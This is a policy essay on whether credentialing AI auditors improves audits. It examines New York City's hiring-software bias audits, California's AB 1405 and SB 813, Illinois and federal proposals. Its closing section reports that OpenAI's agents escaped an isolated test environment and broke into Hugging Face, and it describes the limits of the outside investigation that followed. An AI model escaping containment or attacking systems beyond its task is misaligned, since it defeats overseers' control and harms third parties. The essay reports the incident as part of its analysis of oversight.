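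Hospitals could apparently do better while inspectors were in the building, but they did not keep it up. An unannounced visit prevents an organisation from preparing, so inspectors see more of its normal conduct when they arrive, but the visit does not make the improvement last. A certifier that wants lasting change would have to return often or collect evidence that does not require inspectors to be present.

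### A voluntary certificate for AI developers

The OHSAS result gives some support to certifying how AI developers manage safety, because it suggests that a standard made up entirely of procedures can reduce harm. But workplace injuries are frequent and their causes are mostly familiar, so a company that follows good procedures knows what to guard against, while an AI developer may not.

Which developers would apply depends on what the certificate requires. If they can earn it with policy documents, the company with the worst reputation has the most to gain and can write the documents as easily as any other. If the certifier tests released models without warning and publishes failures, applying is riskier for a developer whose safeguards don't work than for one whose safeguards do. A government could check which kind of developer was applying by recording each company's incidents before certification.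 These records would be useful even before anyone could estimate the certificate's effect.

Voluntary certification also has no direct effect on careless developers that never apply. If such developers cause most of the harm, there is better evidence for random compulsory checks than for certification.

### A certificate that helps in court

Whether certified organisations are safer matters more if a certificate protects them against lawsuits, and California already gives some legal weight to an AI audit. Legal protection would encourage developers to apply, but those who expect to be sued would benefit most.

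Suppose a certificate costs $1 million and halves the damages a developer has to pay. A careful developer that expects to pay $1 million in damages would save $500,000, which is less than the fee. A careless one that expects to pay $10 million would save $5 million. If the audit passed everyone, only the careless developer would have a financial reason to apply. To remove that reason, the audit would have to fail careless applicants more than 80 per cent of the time, because a 20 per cent chance of saving $5 million is worth $1 million. The careful developer would still need some other reason to apply, such as customers who ask for the certificate. These figures are invented, but the problem arises whenever the protection is worth more to dangerous companies than to safe ones.

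Legal protection could also make certified developers less careful, since they would bear less of the cost of an accident. Lam and colleagues suggest that malpractice suits may partly explain why accredited and state-inspected hospitals performed so similarly, because the threat of being sued pushes both to provide good care. If a certificate weakened this threat, the public would be worse off unless certification improved safety by at least as much as the weaker threat reduced it.

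Edelman proposes that certifiers could be liable for their worst mistakes if they fell short of a reasonable standard of care. TRUSTe's terms instead put the risk on users by forbidding them to rely on its certificates. It would be odd for a court to rely on an AI certificate if the issuer refused to accept responsibility for it.

A certificate with legal force should therefore need stronger evidence than one that customers are free to ignore, because if it is wrong, an injured person may wrongly lose a claim. Before giving a certificate that force, a government should at least know that certified developers cause less harm than similar uncertified ones. It could test this by first issuing the certificate without legal protection, then add the protection only if the certified developers turned out to be safer.

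## New York City's mandatory bias audits of hiring software

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required bias audits of software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. Researchers have found more than 100 published audits, the first sizeable record of compulsory AI audits. The city does not license the auditors, so the record shows what happens when a law requires audits without testing the people who do them.

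### What the law covers and who may audit

An employer covered by the law must hire an independent auditor every year to compare how the software treats people of different sexes and races. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants that it uses the software. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. These duties fall on the employer, but *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) explains that most employers rent the software from a vendor and cannot see how it works.

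The law applies only if the software "substantially" assists or replaces human judgment. Under the city's rules, this means that the employer relies on the software's score alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The law therefore covers an employer that gives the score a weight of 40 per cent and an interview and a CV 30 per cent each. If the same employer instead gave the interview 40 per cent and the score 30, it would not need an audit.

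An independent auditor is an expert with no financial stake in the employer or in the result. The employer still chooses and pays the auditor, who needs no licence, examination or accreditation. Cen and Alur point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) that the rules also let the auditor decide how to access the software and what evidence to collect.

For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners involved with the law. Groves's *Code & conduct* (2024), a policy report on the same research, lists data analytics companies, law firms and AI governance start-ups among the firms offering audit-related services. Some only prepared employers for an audit, while others carried it out, advised on reducing bias or certified that another firm had done the audit properly.

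### The impact ratio

The law limits auditors' freedom over the calculation. For software that selects applicants, the auditor finds each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants who advance, and divides it by the highest group's rate to get the impact ratio. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, give the example of 100 men and 100 women who apply for a job. If 50 men and 40 women advance, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the women's impact ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. The auditor repeats the calculation for each race and for combinations such as Black women.

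American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, and Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. The law allows an employer whose software has a ratio of 0.5 to publish the audit and keep using the software, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

Some software scores applicants instead of selecting them. The auditor then counts how many people in each group scored above the median, the middle score of the whole sample. This can hide a large difference in who advances. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 500 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1, so the audit shows no disparity. But if the employer interviews only the top 200 scorers and 140 of them are men, 14 per cent of the men and 6 per cent of the women advance, a ratio of about 0.43. Gerchick and colleagues consider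 the median unrealistic because employers set their own cut-offs.

### Why so few employers published an audit

In late 2023 Wright and colleagues asked 155 students to look for audits as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers. The researchers then checked what the students found. Only 18 employers had posted an audit, and 13 had posted a notice to applicants. Of the 267 employers with jobs open in New York City, 14 (5 per cent) had posted an audit. The students may have missed some audits, since employers put them in obscure places such as the footer of a website. But the researchers drew their sample from a list that included employers already known to have published an audit, so the rate among employers in general may be lower.

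The other 95 per cent did not necessarily break the law. An employer without an audit on its website may not use such software, may give the score too little weight for the law to apply, or may be keeping its audit private. Outsiders cannot tell which, because the employer decides whether the law covers it and does not have to explain. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". They could count the employers that had complied, but not those that had broken the law. Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

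Some employers may have been right to conclude that the law did not require them to audit their hiring software. ION Analytics' *NYC AI Audit Law* reports that several clients of one practitioner dropped their audits after the final rules of April 2023 narrowed the definition of the software covered. The clients said that people were sufficiently involved in their hiring decisions.

Other audits exist, but employers have not published them. Several audit firms told Groves and colleagues that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. An employer may have a good financial reason to withhold an audit, because a low impact ratio could help an applicant sue for discrimination. A federal discrimination case can cost much more than the maximum fine for ignoring the law, which Wright and colleagues put at $547,500 a year (365 days at $1,500). An employer is also unlikely to be fined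 if nobody checks whether it has complied.

The New York State Comptroller reviewed how well the city had enforced Local Law 144. The review covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and faulted both the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance checks. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17, according to a company blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*.

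The department received two complaints in two years. This is weak evidence of how many employers obeyed the law, because applicants who never learn that software scored them don't know to complain. Those who wanted to complain might not have got through, since only 3 of the Comptroller's 12 test calls reached the right place.

The Comptroller's findings make it harder to blame the missing audits on the law's narrow scope alone. If even some of the 17 problems were real violations, the city was failing to enforce the law against employers the law covered. But nobody has a list of employers that use the software, so we don't know how many audits are missing because of scope and how many because of poor enforcement.

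The department has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting, which sells these audits. DLA Piper, a law firm, told employers in January 2026 to prepare for stricter enforcement. In August 2026 the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) still described the law as in effect and listed the enforcement gaps among the developments employers should know about. A count of investigations or fines would be better evidence that enforcement has changed than these promises and predictions.

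### What was wrong with the published audits

Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports by 11 audit firms. In 53 per cent of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. Wright and colleagues had found that nearly all of 386 ratios were above 0.8. The two results are compatible because each audit contains many ratios, and the 53 per cent includes audits with only one low ratio. The newer result also shows that fear of lawsuits does not suppress every unflattering audit.

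The biggest problem was missing information about applicants. In 83 per cent of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some of the people the software had assessed. In the example of 100 men and 100 women, suppose that 20 more people applied without stating their sex. If all 20 were women and none advanced, the women's selection rate would be 40 out of 120 and their impact ratio 0.67, a clear cause for concern. If all 20 women advanced, the ratio would be 1, meaning that women and men were selected at the same rate. The audit would report 0.8 in both cases.

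Gerchick and colleagues made the same calculation for the real audits that disclosed how many people were missing. In the worst case, 70 per cent of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing people probably don't all belong to one group. When they assumed that the missing people had the same mix of races and sexes as the others, the figure fell to 28 per cent.

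Auditors can do little about missing data on applicants' race and sex if the employer never collected it. *Code & conduct* includes one auditor's account of a client that had no records and assumed half its applicants were women. Some auditors guessed race and sex from people's names, which the law prohibits.

Other faults look more like poor auditing. In some tables, the selection rate did not equal the number of people selected divided by the number who applied. In 54 per cent of audits, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which is impossible under the law's definition because each group's rate is divided by the highest rate. Often this happened because auditors disagreed about which groups to include when finding the highest rate, so the rules may be partly to blame.

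The rules also let auditors use "test data" when an employer has too few real records, and 16 per cent of the reports did so. Some of these auditors generated applicants' scores at random. With enough invented applicants, about half of every group will score above the median, so the impact ratios will be close to 1 however biased the software is. One audit firm said tools had "passed" even when it had no demographic information for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that firm had failed a tool.

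### Which weaknesses an auditor licence would address

New York has too few audits, and many of those it has are poor. Unqualified auditors can explain only the second weakness, and only in part:

| Weakness | Evidence | Would testing auditors' competence help? |
|---|---|---|
| Employers publish no audit | 18 audits from 391 employers | No, the causes are scope and enforcement |
| Applicants' race or sex is missing | 83% of audits | Very little, because employers hold the records |
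| Auditors compare scores at the median | The rules require it | No |
| Impact ratios are above 1 | 54% of audits | Partly, though clearer rules would also help |
| Auditors invent scores | Some of the 16% of reports with test data | Probably |

The last two rows support requiring a licence. Calculating an impact ratio is easier than detecting dangerous advice from a chatbot, yet some auditors got it wrong. A practical test with planted errors could keep such auditors out. *Code & conduct* recommends approved standards of practice, a public register of certified auditors and an oversight body that checks their work.

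But an auditor who invents scores may know that they are worthless and use them because the client has nothing better. An examination would not stop her, just as certificates did not stop Gujarat's pollution auditors from reporting false readings. New York's employers, like Gujarat's factories, choose their own auditors, so they can look for a lenient one.

A licence could help with unpublished audits if it required auditors to send every completed audit to the city. The department would then know which employers had paid for an audit and kept it private. However, the city could require the same of unlicensed auditors, and Gerchick and colleagues propose a simpler version, in which employers must submit their audits to a public register. Neither approach would help with employers that never commission an audit because they have decided the law does not apply to them.

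New York's experience therefore gives only modest support to licensing auditors. Some audits were incompetent, but licensing alone would still leave a government with few audits, based on incomplete records, and no duty to act on the results. New York also had no licensed auditors to compare with the unlicensed ones, so its experience cannot show how much better their audits would have been.

### Whether hiring became fairer

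None of these studies measures a change in discrimination. Wright and colleagues argue that the law should be judged by whether it reduces discrimination where employers use this software, and that null compliance makes it impossible to know whether it does.

Comparing audits from year to year does not solve the problem. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 audit reports from 2023, but only 13 of them had a follow-up report in 2024. Some of the later reports appeared to use data from the same period as the earlier ones, and few gave enough detail to tell whether the software had changed.

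Average impact ratios could also rise without any improvement in hiring. Suppose ten employers publish audits, five with a ratio of 0.9 and five with 0.7, for an average of 0.8. If three with 0.7 stop publishing, the average rises to about 0.84, although every applicant has the same chance as before.

Evidence that the software had become fairer, or that employers had stopped using it, would not be enough to show that the law had reduced discrimination in hiring. One company told Wright and colleagues that it no longer used such tools for jobs in New York City. Its applicants now presumably depend more on human recruiters. The law does not require audits of these recruiters, who may discriminate less or more than the software.

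New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) could produce a little evidence about public jobs, because it requires the city's technology department to study how algorithmic tools affect city employees, including the hiring process. The law does not specifically require the study to measure discrimination, and it sets no deadline for completing it. It leaves the audit requirement unchanged.

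## American laws of 2026 that register, designate or license AI auditors

New York City made employers buy audits but set no requirements for who could become an auditor. On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed two acts that regulate AI auditors, but neither requires anyone to have an AI system audited. AB 1405 makes auditors register with the state before they do certain work. SB 813 lets them apply to become an independent verification organisation (IVO), an auditor that the state has designated as expert in assessing the risks of AI systems. Illinois legislators chose to require audits but not to license auditors, and a draft bill in Congress would do both.

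### Compulsory registration under AB 1405

From 1 January 2029 nobody may "offer, sell, or conduct a covered AI audit" without registering with California's Government Operations Agency. The enacted text, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), defines a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. California already requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If such a developer hires Mara in 2029 to check that it follows its framework, she will have to register. If a company hires her only to test whether its medicine chatbot recommends dangerous doses, she probably won't, unless a state law requires the safeguards she is testing. The act therefore covers auditors who check compliance more clearly than evaluators who look for unknown dangers.

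To register, Mara pays an annual fee and gives the agency her contact details, the California laws under which she audits, any certificates she holds and a short description of her services. She also submits her standard operating procedure, in which she must name the standards she applies and describe the basis for any claims she makes about the accuracy, reliability or validity of her methods. She does not have to take an examination or hold a degree. The agency must state on its website that registration is not an endorsement. Mara must show her registration number on her advertisements, but the act does not require her to include the disclaimer, so clients who see only the number may mistake it for approval.

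An earlier version of the bill would have required more evidence. The Senate Committee on Governmental Organization's *AB 1405* (2025), an analysis of the bill, records that the bill's author agreed to require "documentation substantiating any claims" about an auditor's methods. Auditors would also have had to describe their methods in enough detail for a third party to judge. An auditor who claimed to catch most dangerous advice would have needed records to support the claim, whereas the enacted wording lets her explain that it rests on long experience and redact trade secrets. Neither version would have required such evidence from an auditor who made no claims.

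The act's rules of conduct are more demanding than its entry requirements. An auditor may not check her own work, or audit a company in which she has an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair her independence. A firm may not assign anyone who, in the past 12 months, worked for the client on the matter under audit. The team must have the necessary skills between them and must follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available". This is a large exception, because the field has no agreed standard for a rigorous audit.

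The act does little to limit pressure from clients. Reasonable payment for an audit is not by itself a prohibited interest, so the company can still choose and pay its auditor, as Gujarat's factories did. The 2025 version would have barred an auditor from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The enacted version bars her from seeking or accepting one only while she is taking part in the audit, so Mara could start work for the chatbot company the week after she signs her report.

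The report must describe the audit's limits, including any material gaps in the evidence or access the auditor had. A reader could learn from it that the company had let her test only a demonstration version. But the act requires her to give the report only to the company. The agency will know who conducts covered audits but not what the auditors find, so it will not be able to tell whether audits are improving. It may obtain information when it investigates a complaint, and auditors must keep their documentation for ten years. Few outsiders will see a report, so most useful complaints will probably come from the auditors' own employees, whom the act protects from retaliation.

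If the agency finds a violation, it can remove the auditor from the register after giving her a chance to correct the problem or contest the decision. From 2029, a removed auditor cannot do covered audits. In this respect registration will work like a licence, although the state will not have tested auditors' competence.

Accountants are subject to different rules. The act treats certified public accountants who follow their profession's own standards as meeting its requirements for reports and independence, and the California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints against them. This avoids regulating accountants twice, and their professional code requires competence. But an accountancy examination does not test whether someone can find a fault in an AI system. The federal inspections that seem to have improved accountants' work cover audits of public companies' accounts, and probably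 would not extend to AI audits.

The act gave the agency until 1 January 2029 to open the register. After signing the act, Newsom brought that deadline forward to 1 December 2027 through the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26*, signed on 18 September 2026. The order does not mention the section that bans unregistered auditors, so the ban still begins on 1 January 2029. If the agency opens the register on the last permitted day, registration will be voluntary for 13 months. During that time the state could compare registered and unregistered auditors, if it had some way to see their reports and allowed for the possibility that more careful auditors register first.

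### Voluntary designation under SB 813

An auditor can work without being designated an IVO. The act, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the agency until 1 January 2028 to publish its criteria for designating IVOs. Newsom's order moves that deadline up to 1 May 2027. Neither the act nor the order sets a date for the first designation.

Applicants must describe their qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use, and supply documents that let the agency verify what they say. The agency must consider at least whether the applicant can assess the risks of an AI system, whether it has people with enough technical expertise, how it handles conflicts of interest, and whether it is independent of the companies it assesses. An IVO may accept payment from those companies at market rates as long as the fee does not depend on the result, but this condition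 removes only the most obvious incentive to be lenient.

The act does not require the agency to test whether applicants can find faults, but it lets the agency add its own criteria. Officials could still introduce a practical test with planted faults before the May deadline, which would give them evidence of competence as well as credentials. Without such a test, designation will depend on how well applicants describe their methods.

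Starting a year or more after designation, each IVO must send the agency and the legislature an annual report. The report summarises the IVO's standards and methods and describes any changes to its application or to funding and governance that bear on its independence. The IVO need not report how many faults it found, how many it later learned it had missed, or what companies did about its findings. Earlier versions of the bill would have required IVOs to report whether existing measures were adequate to reduce observed and potential risks, according to successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), though that assessment would still have been the IVO's own judgment.

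The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. These must take account of misleading reports, conflicts of interest, poor records, weak cybersecurity and conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's competence. Repeatedly missing serious faults might count as such conduct, if someone discovered the faults and reported them to the agency.

Perhaps few auditors will apply. The software engineering examination closed after most software engineers found they could work without it, and SB 813 explicitly does not require any developer to hire an IVO or undergo an audit. Auditors might apply because they expect California to make IVO audits compulsory later, or because developers want the designation for its reputation. The designation's value in court is a weaker reason.

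### What an audit is worth in court

SB 813 began in 2025 as a bill about legal liability. The state attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone who then sued, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the evidence showed otherwise. As in the earlier example of certificates and damages, such protection can be worth most to developers who expect the most lawsuits.

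The enacted version is much weaker. It provides that, in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the act is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". Suppose someone is poisoned after following the medicine chatbot's advice and sues the company. The company can cite its audit as a sign that it took care. The injured person can answer that Mara's report mentioned the dangerous doses and the company ignored it. Even without the new provision, a judge might have considered the audit for either argument.

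The wording does not require that an IVO performed the audit or that the system passed. A company could cite an audit by an auditor that is not an IVO, if the audit followed a suitable standard. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* says that an audit can help reduce a company's legal liability. That gives companies some reason to buy an audit, but not necessarily from an IVO.

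### The evidence lawmakers had

California legislators repeatedly tried to require AI audits before they regulated auditors. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July 2026 analysis, *SB 813* (2026), lists four bills that required audits in earlier versions, before legislators removed the requirement or the governor vetoed the bill. One was SB 53, the 2025 act on safety frameworks. According to an earlier committee analysis, legislators removed independent audits from that bill, which were to start in 2030, to address opponents' concerns.

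The committee traced these failures partly to the state of the profession. It quoted a letter in which the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other trade associations called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" and complained that it lacked standard audit procedures, rules of professional conduct and enough resources for complex audits. The committee inferred from this that the main obstacle to compulsory audits was the absence of a framework for deciding who may do them.

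Both sides used the field's immaturity as an argument. The associations wanted standards and qualified people to exist before the state regulated auditors, while the bills' supporters thought regulation would help produce them. The associations' members would probably have to pay for compulsory audits, which gives them a reason to exaggerate. Hundreds of companies sell AI assurance in Britain, and several firms produced New York's published audits, so "virtually non-existent" is wrong about the number of sellers, though it is much closer to the truth about agreed methods.

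In the same letter, the opponents asked for auditors with "appropriate certification" who would face legal consequences for misconduct. AB 1405 provides some of these consequences but no test of expertise, so the credential California adopted is less strict on expertise than the one they requested.

Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill "premature" in testimony that Citizen Portal reported, and warned that a registry without clear standards would encourage audits of inconsistent quality and "breed distrust". New York's experience partly supports her warning, since auditors there calculated the same ratio in different ways. But they had no registry, so a registry is not what makes audits inconsistent. The greater danger is probably that an official number would make poor audits look trustworthy.

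In 2026 the Chamber also objected to the commission that SB 813 then proposed, arguing that seven members could not know enough about AI in every field it affects, including medicine, finance and transport. TechNet argued that a separate Californian scheme would complicate compliance "without a clear corresponding improvement in safety outcomes". That argument came close to asking for outcome evidence, but TechNet wanted consistent rules across states and did not propose a test of whether the scheme worked.

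Supporters relied mainly on analogy and expert advice. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) said that compulsory audits prevent a "race to the bottom" in which companies skimp on safety. It also quoted NTIA's recommendation that government work with others to create certificates for auditors. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the bill, compared AI audits with financial ones. TechEquity Action, an advocacy group, cited automated systems with error rates above 90 per cent that had affected access to unemployment benefits and health insurance, and said audits "may have caught" the errors.

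The 2026 analysis, from a committee that Bauer-Kahan chaired, gave three examples of outside scrutiny. An audit found that American Airlines' booking software put the airline's own flights first. ProPublica journalists reported racial disparities in COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending. Twitter users noticed that the site's image-cropping tool favoured white faces, which the company later confirmed. These cases are reasonable evidence that outsiders can find faults in AI systems, but they provide little evidence about whether credentials help, since journalists and ordinary users made two of the three discoveries.

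Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, made the most modest case for the register, that it would help companies find an auditor. The register could do that even if audits did not improve. Bauer-Kahan argued at the signing that industry should not "grade its own homework" (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). This supports using outside auditors, but a company can already hire one who has no credential.

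By the final votes on SB 813, AI agents had attacked other companies' systems and the idea of outside checks was popular. Jefferson Public Radio cites a spring 2026 Carnegie Endowment survey in which roughly three in four Californians said the government should require tests of advanced models. LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) records votes of 67 to 6 in the Assembly and 39 to 0 in the Senate. Of the four grades of evidence, though, legislators had only expert opinion and analogy. None of the research in the committees' analyses compared the audits of credentialed and uncredentialed AI auditors, and probably no one had done such research.

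### Whether California owed a sunrise plan

California requires a plan before legislators consider a new state board or category of licensed professional, but the committees' analyses of these bills do not mention one. The Senate first sent SB 813 to its committee on business, professions and economic development, but the bill left that committee in March 2025 without a hearing, and the Judiciary Committee considered it instead.

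The enacted laws probably did not need a plan. AB 1405 gives the register to an existing agency and does not call the credential a licence, and SB 813 creates only a voluntary designation. One could still argue that AB 1405 creates a licensed occupation in substance, because from 2029 the state can exclude people from the work. The case for a plan was stronger before August 2026, when legislators removed a proposed seven-member state commission from SB 813.

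A plan might not have changed the outcome, but it would have had to include performance standards for a later review of the new profession, and neither act contains any. AB 1405 requires the agency to review its fees and its system for reporting misconduct, and SB 813 requires it to keep its criteria in line with changes in law, technology and good practice. The agency could meet these requirements without finding out whether audits had improved.

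### "Demonstrable outcomes" and the pilots

The June 2026 draft of SB 813 came closer to requiring results. The proposed commission would have written an "advanced safety standard" for AI systems that go well beyond the legal minimum and achieve "demonstrable outcomes" for safety, efficacy, reliability and security. IVOs were to be auditors with demonstrated expertise in judging whether systems had done so. For the medicine chatbot, this suggests that an IVO would have needed to show both that the company had a procedure for preventing dangerous doses and that the chatbot seldom gave them in use.

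The enacted law defines an IVO as an auditor with expertise in assessing the risks of an AI system and identifying the metrics and methods for that assessment. It no longer mentions verifying that a system has reached and will keep an appropriate level of risk, as the June draft did.

Even the June wording covered the outcomes of AI systems rather than the outcomes of the scheme. An IVO could have confirmed that a chatbot was safe without anyone learning whether designating the IVO had contributed to that safety. Another provision addressed the scheme more directly by allowing the commission to run voluntary pilots "to evaluate the effectiveness of standards". In such a pilot, the commission could have compared incidents among developers that adopted the standard with incidents among those that did not.

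The enacted law also omits the draft's pilots. They were optional, so the commission might never have run one, and they would have tested the standards for AI systems more directly than they tested the auditors. Still, the pilot provision was the only one in the draft that allowed for measuring whether any part of the scheme worked. The enacted law does not forbid the agency from running a pilot on its own initiative.

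### Proposals to turn designation into a licence

Newsom's September order gave the agency until 16 November to report on the "technical feasibility and potential efficacy" of several changes that would strengthen the law. One would require large developers to keep designated IVOs on site to carry out periodic audits and evaluations. Others would have IVOs approve the standards for verifying companies' safety reports and regularly check that a "kill switch" for shutting down a model works. Newsom was right to ask about efficacy, but in two months the state could only gather expert opinion and existing research. It could not test embedded IVOs because it had not yet designated any.

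The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, appeared on 18 November. Four outside experts advised on it, two of whom specialise in the governance or regulation of technology. The accompanying announcement, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), recommends independent testing throughout the training, development and release of AI models. It bases this recommendation on danger, citing companies' efforts to have AI build new AI and dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped their test environments. These are good reasons to want more checks, but they do not show whether a licensed auditor would have found the faults sooner than an unlicensed one.

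According to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026), the report recommends that the state license IVOs and be able to revoke the licences of those that lack independence or technical expertise. The state can already withdraw a designation under SB 813, but an auditor that loses its designation may carry on auditing. Licensing would let the state stop that auditor from working. The power to license would matter far more if audits became compulsory, as the report also recommends, because developers could then no longer skip audits when licensed auditors were scarce.

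The article pairs this recommendation with a remark Rif Saurous made to a California Senate hearing in October. Saurous works for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and said auditors were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI laboratories so that the laboratories would keep working with them. His admission is credible because it does not flatter his own organisation. The pressure comes from a developer's freedom to choose another auditor next time, and a developer that could choose among several licensed IVOs would still have that freedom.

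Another of the report's recommendations addresses the pressure directly by suggesting that state officials, instead of AI companies, assign evaluations to auditors. Random assignment was part of the package that cut false reports in Gujarat, so it has some experimental support. The evidence for entry credentials is much weaker. Yet according to Jefferson Public Radio, the report recommends that the state license auditors but only that it "consider" assigning them. Given the evidence from other fields, the report should have recommended assignment more firmly than licensing.

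The report also proposes a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors, to help fund a public computing service. This would make audits more expensive, which is an odd choice when the state is trying to build a market for them. Another proposal would widen the reporting of safety incidents and shorten the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours. This would be more useful for judging the scheme later, because without a reliable count of incidents, nobody could tell whether licensing had reduced them. All the report's proposals remain advice until legislators, who return on 7 December, turn them into bills.

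Anthropic had proposed something similar to potential federal regulators before the summer's incidents became public. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, in 2024 the company expected the law to eventually require outside tests but was unsure what they should involve. It suggested that the way to find out was to "prototype such a regime and generate evidence about it". By June 2026 it wanted binding rules. Its framework would require developers of advanced AI to engage a qualified independent evaluator regularly, starting within six months of the law's enactment, and to give the evaluator an unredacted risk report and access to their most capable models.

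The framework also recommends "exploring a licensing system to qualify evaluators", and government or pooled funding to keep them financially independent of any one developer. Pooled funding is better supported by evidence than licensing, because it resembles the central pool that paid Gujarat's auditors. Evaluators would publish a review of each developer's risk report and would generally be free to publish their concerns, as long as they protected confidential information. AB 1405, by contrast, requires auditors to report only to the client. Anthropic has an interest in how its own evaluators are chosen, though most of these terms would make it harder for a developer to suppress criticism. The present evidence supports exploring a licence, as the framework recommends, but not much more.

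### Illinois, Congress and the choice of what to regulate

The Illinois legislature passed SB 315 in May 2026. The bill applies to developers of large AI models with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and hire an outside party each year to check that they comply with the law. By July, according to the Assembly committee's analysis, Governor J. B. Pritzker had signalled that he would sign the bill, and OpenAI and Anthropic supported it.

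Illinois's law avoids two of the problems with New York's. Coverage depends on the model and the company's revenue, so a company cannot escape the audit by deciding that its software carries too little weight in a decision. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency can also read the full reports, while the public gets a summary. The audit report must describe the auditors' methods, name the people involved and disclose their conflicts of interest.

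Illinois does not license AI auditors, but it requires them to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Until such standards exist for AI, auditors will have to decide for themselves how much checking is enough.

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which would combine the two approaches. A federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license IVOs, and large developers would have to hire one twice a year to verify their compliance and assess how well they manage risk. The Center would set qualifications and conflict-of-interest rules, review audit results, and suspend or revoke the licences of IVOs that broke the rules. It would also publish periodic summaries of the audits' findings. The draft had not become law by mid-November, when Newsom still described California as filling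 a gap left by the lack of federal rules.

TechNet's letter mentions other schemes, including an IVO proposal in Ohio and a pilot programme in Connecticut. TechNet presents them as a compliance burden, but differences between states can also help researchers if at least one state keeps good records.

The table compares the main schemes. Its entries for Illinois and Congress follow the Assembly committee's description of July 2026.

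| Scheme | Who gets a credential | What they must show | From when | Provision for measuring the scheme's own effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB 1405, California | Everyone who does covered audits | Business details, standards used and the basis for any claims; no test | Register due by 1 December 2027; compulsory from 1 January 2029 | None |
| SB 813, California | Auditors that apply to be IVOs | Expertise, methods and independence | Criteria due by 1 May 2027; no date for the first designation | None |
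| California's November 2026 recommendations | IVOs, by licence | Independence and technical expertise | Not yet law | None announced |
| SB 315, Illinois | Nobody | No entry test; audits must follow accepted standards | Passed by the legislature in May 2026 | None listed, but officials can read the audits |
| Great American AI Act, discussion draft | IVOs, by licence | Qualifications that a federal centre would set | Not law | None listed, but the centre would publish combined findings |

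The federal reports on combined audit findings would be as easy to misread as counts of accountants' warnings. Reported faults could rise because auditors had improved, developers had become more careless, or auditors were reporting more trivial faults. The Center would have to repeat some of the audits to find out which.

Comparing harm in California and Illinois would not reveal much either, because the same models are available in both states. An attack on a Chicago hospital that used a model released from San Francisco would not be evidence for or against either state's rules. Comparing audits is more promising. Some developers may hire a California IVO for their Illinois audit while others hire an auditor without the designation, and Illinois officials will be able to read both kinds of report. If someone re-examined the same developers, officials could check whether the IVOs' reports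 were more accurate, though they would have to allow for the possibility that the most careful developers had chosen IVOs.

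## What outside evaluators at AI laboratories have shown so far

By mid-November 2026 California had not designated any IVOs, but outside evaluators had been testing AI models for years without a credential. Their published work is the closest thing the occupation has to a track record. It includes reports of faults that developers later fixed, and of a model breaking into a real website during an evaluator's test.

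### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, could exploit security flaws. The agents escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI asked two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the incident, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

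*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices by two METR employees and one from Redwood. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine, and their seven questions concerned the agents and the test. The terms excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the break-in and the quality of OpenAI's planned fixes. The investigators could not run the internal research model behind most of the attack because OpenAI had closed off access to it. They could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also questioned nine researchers in some depth.

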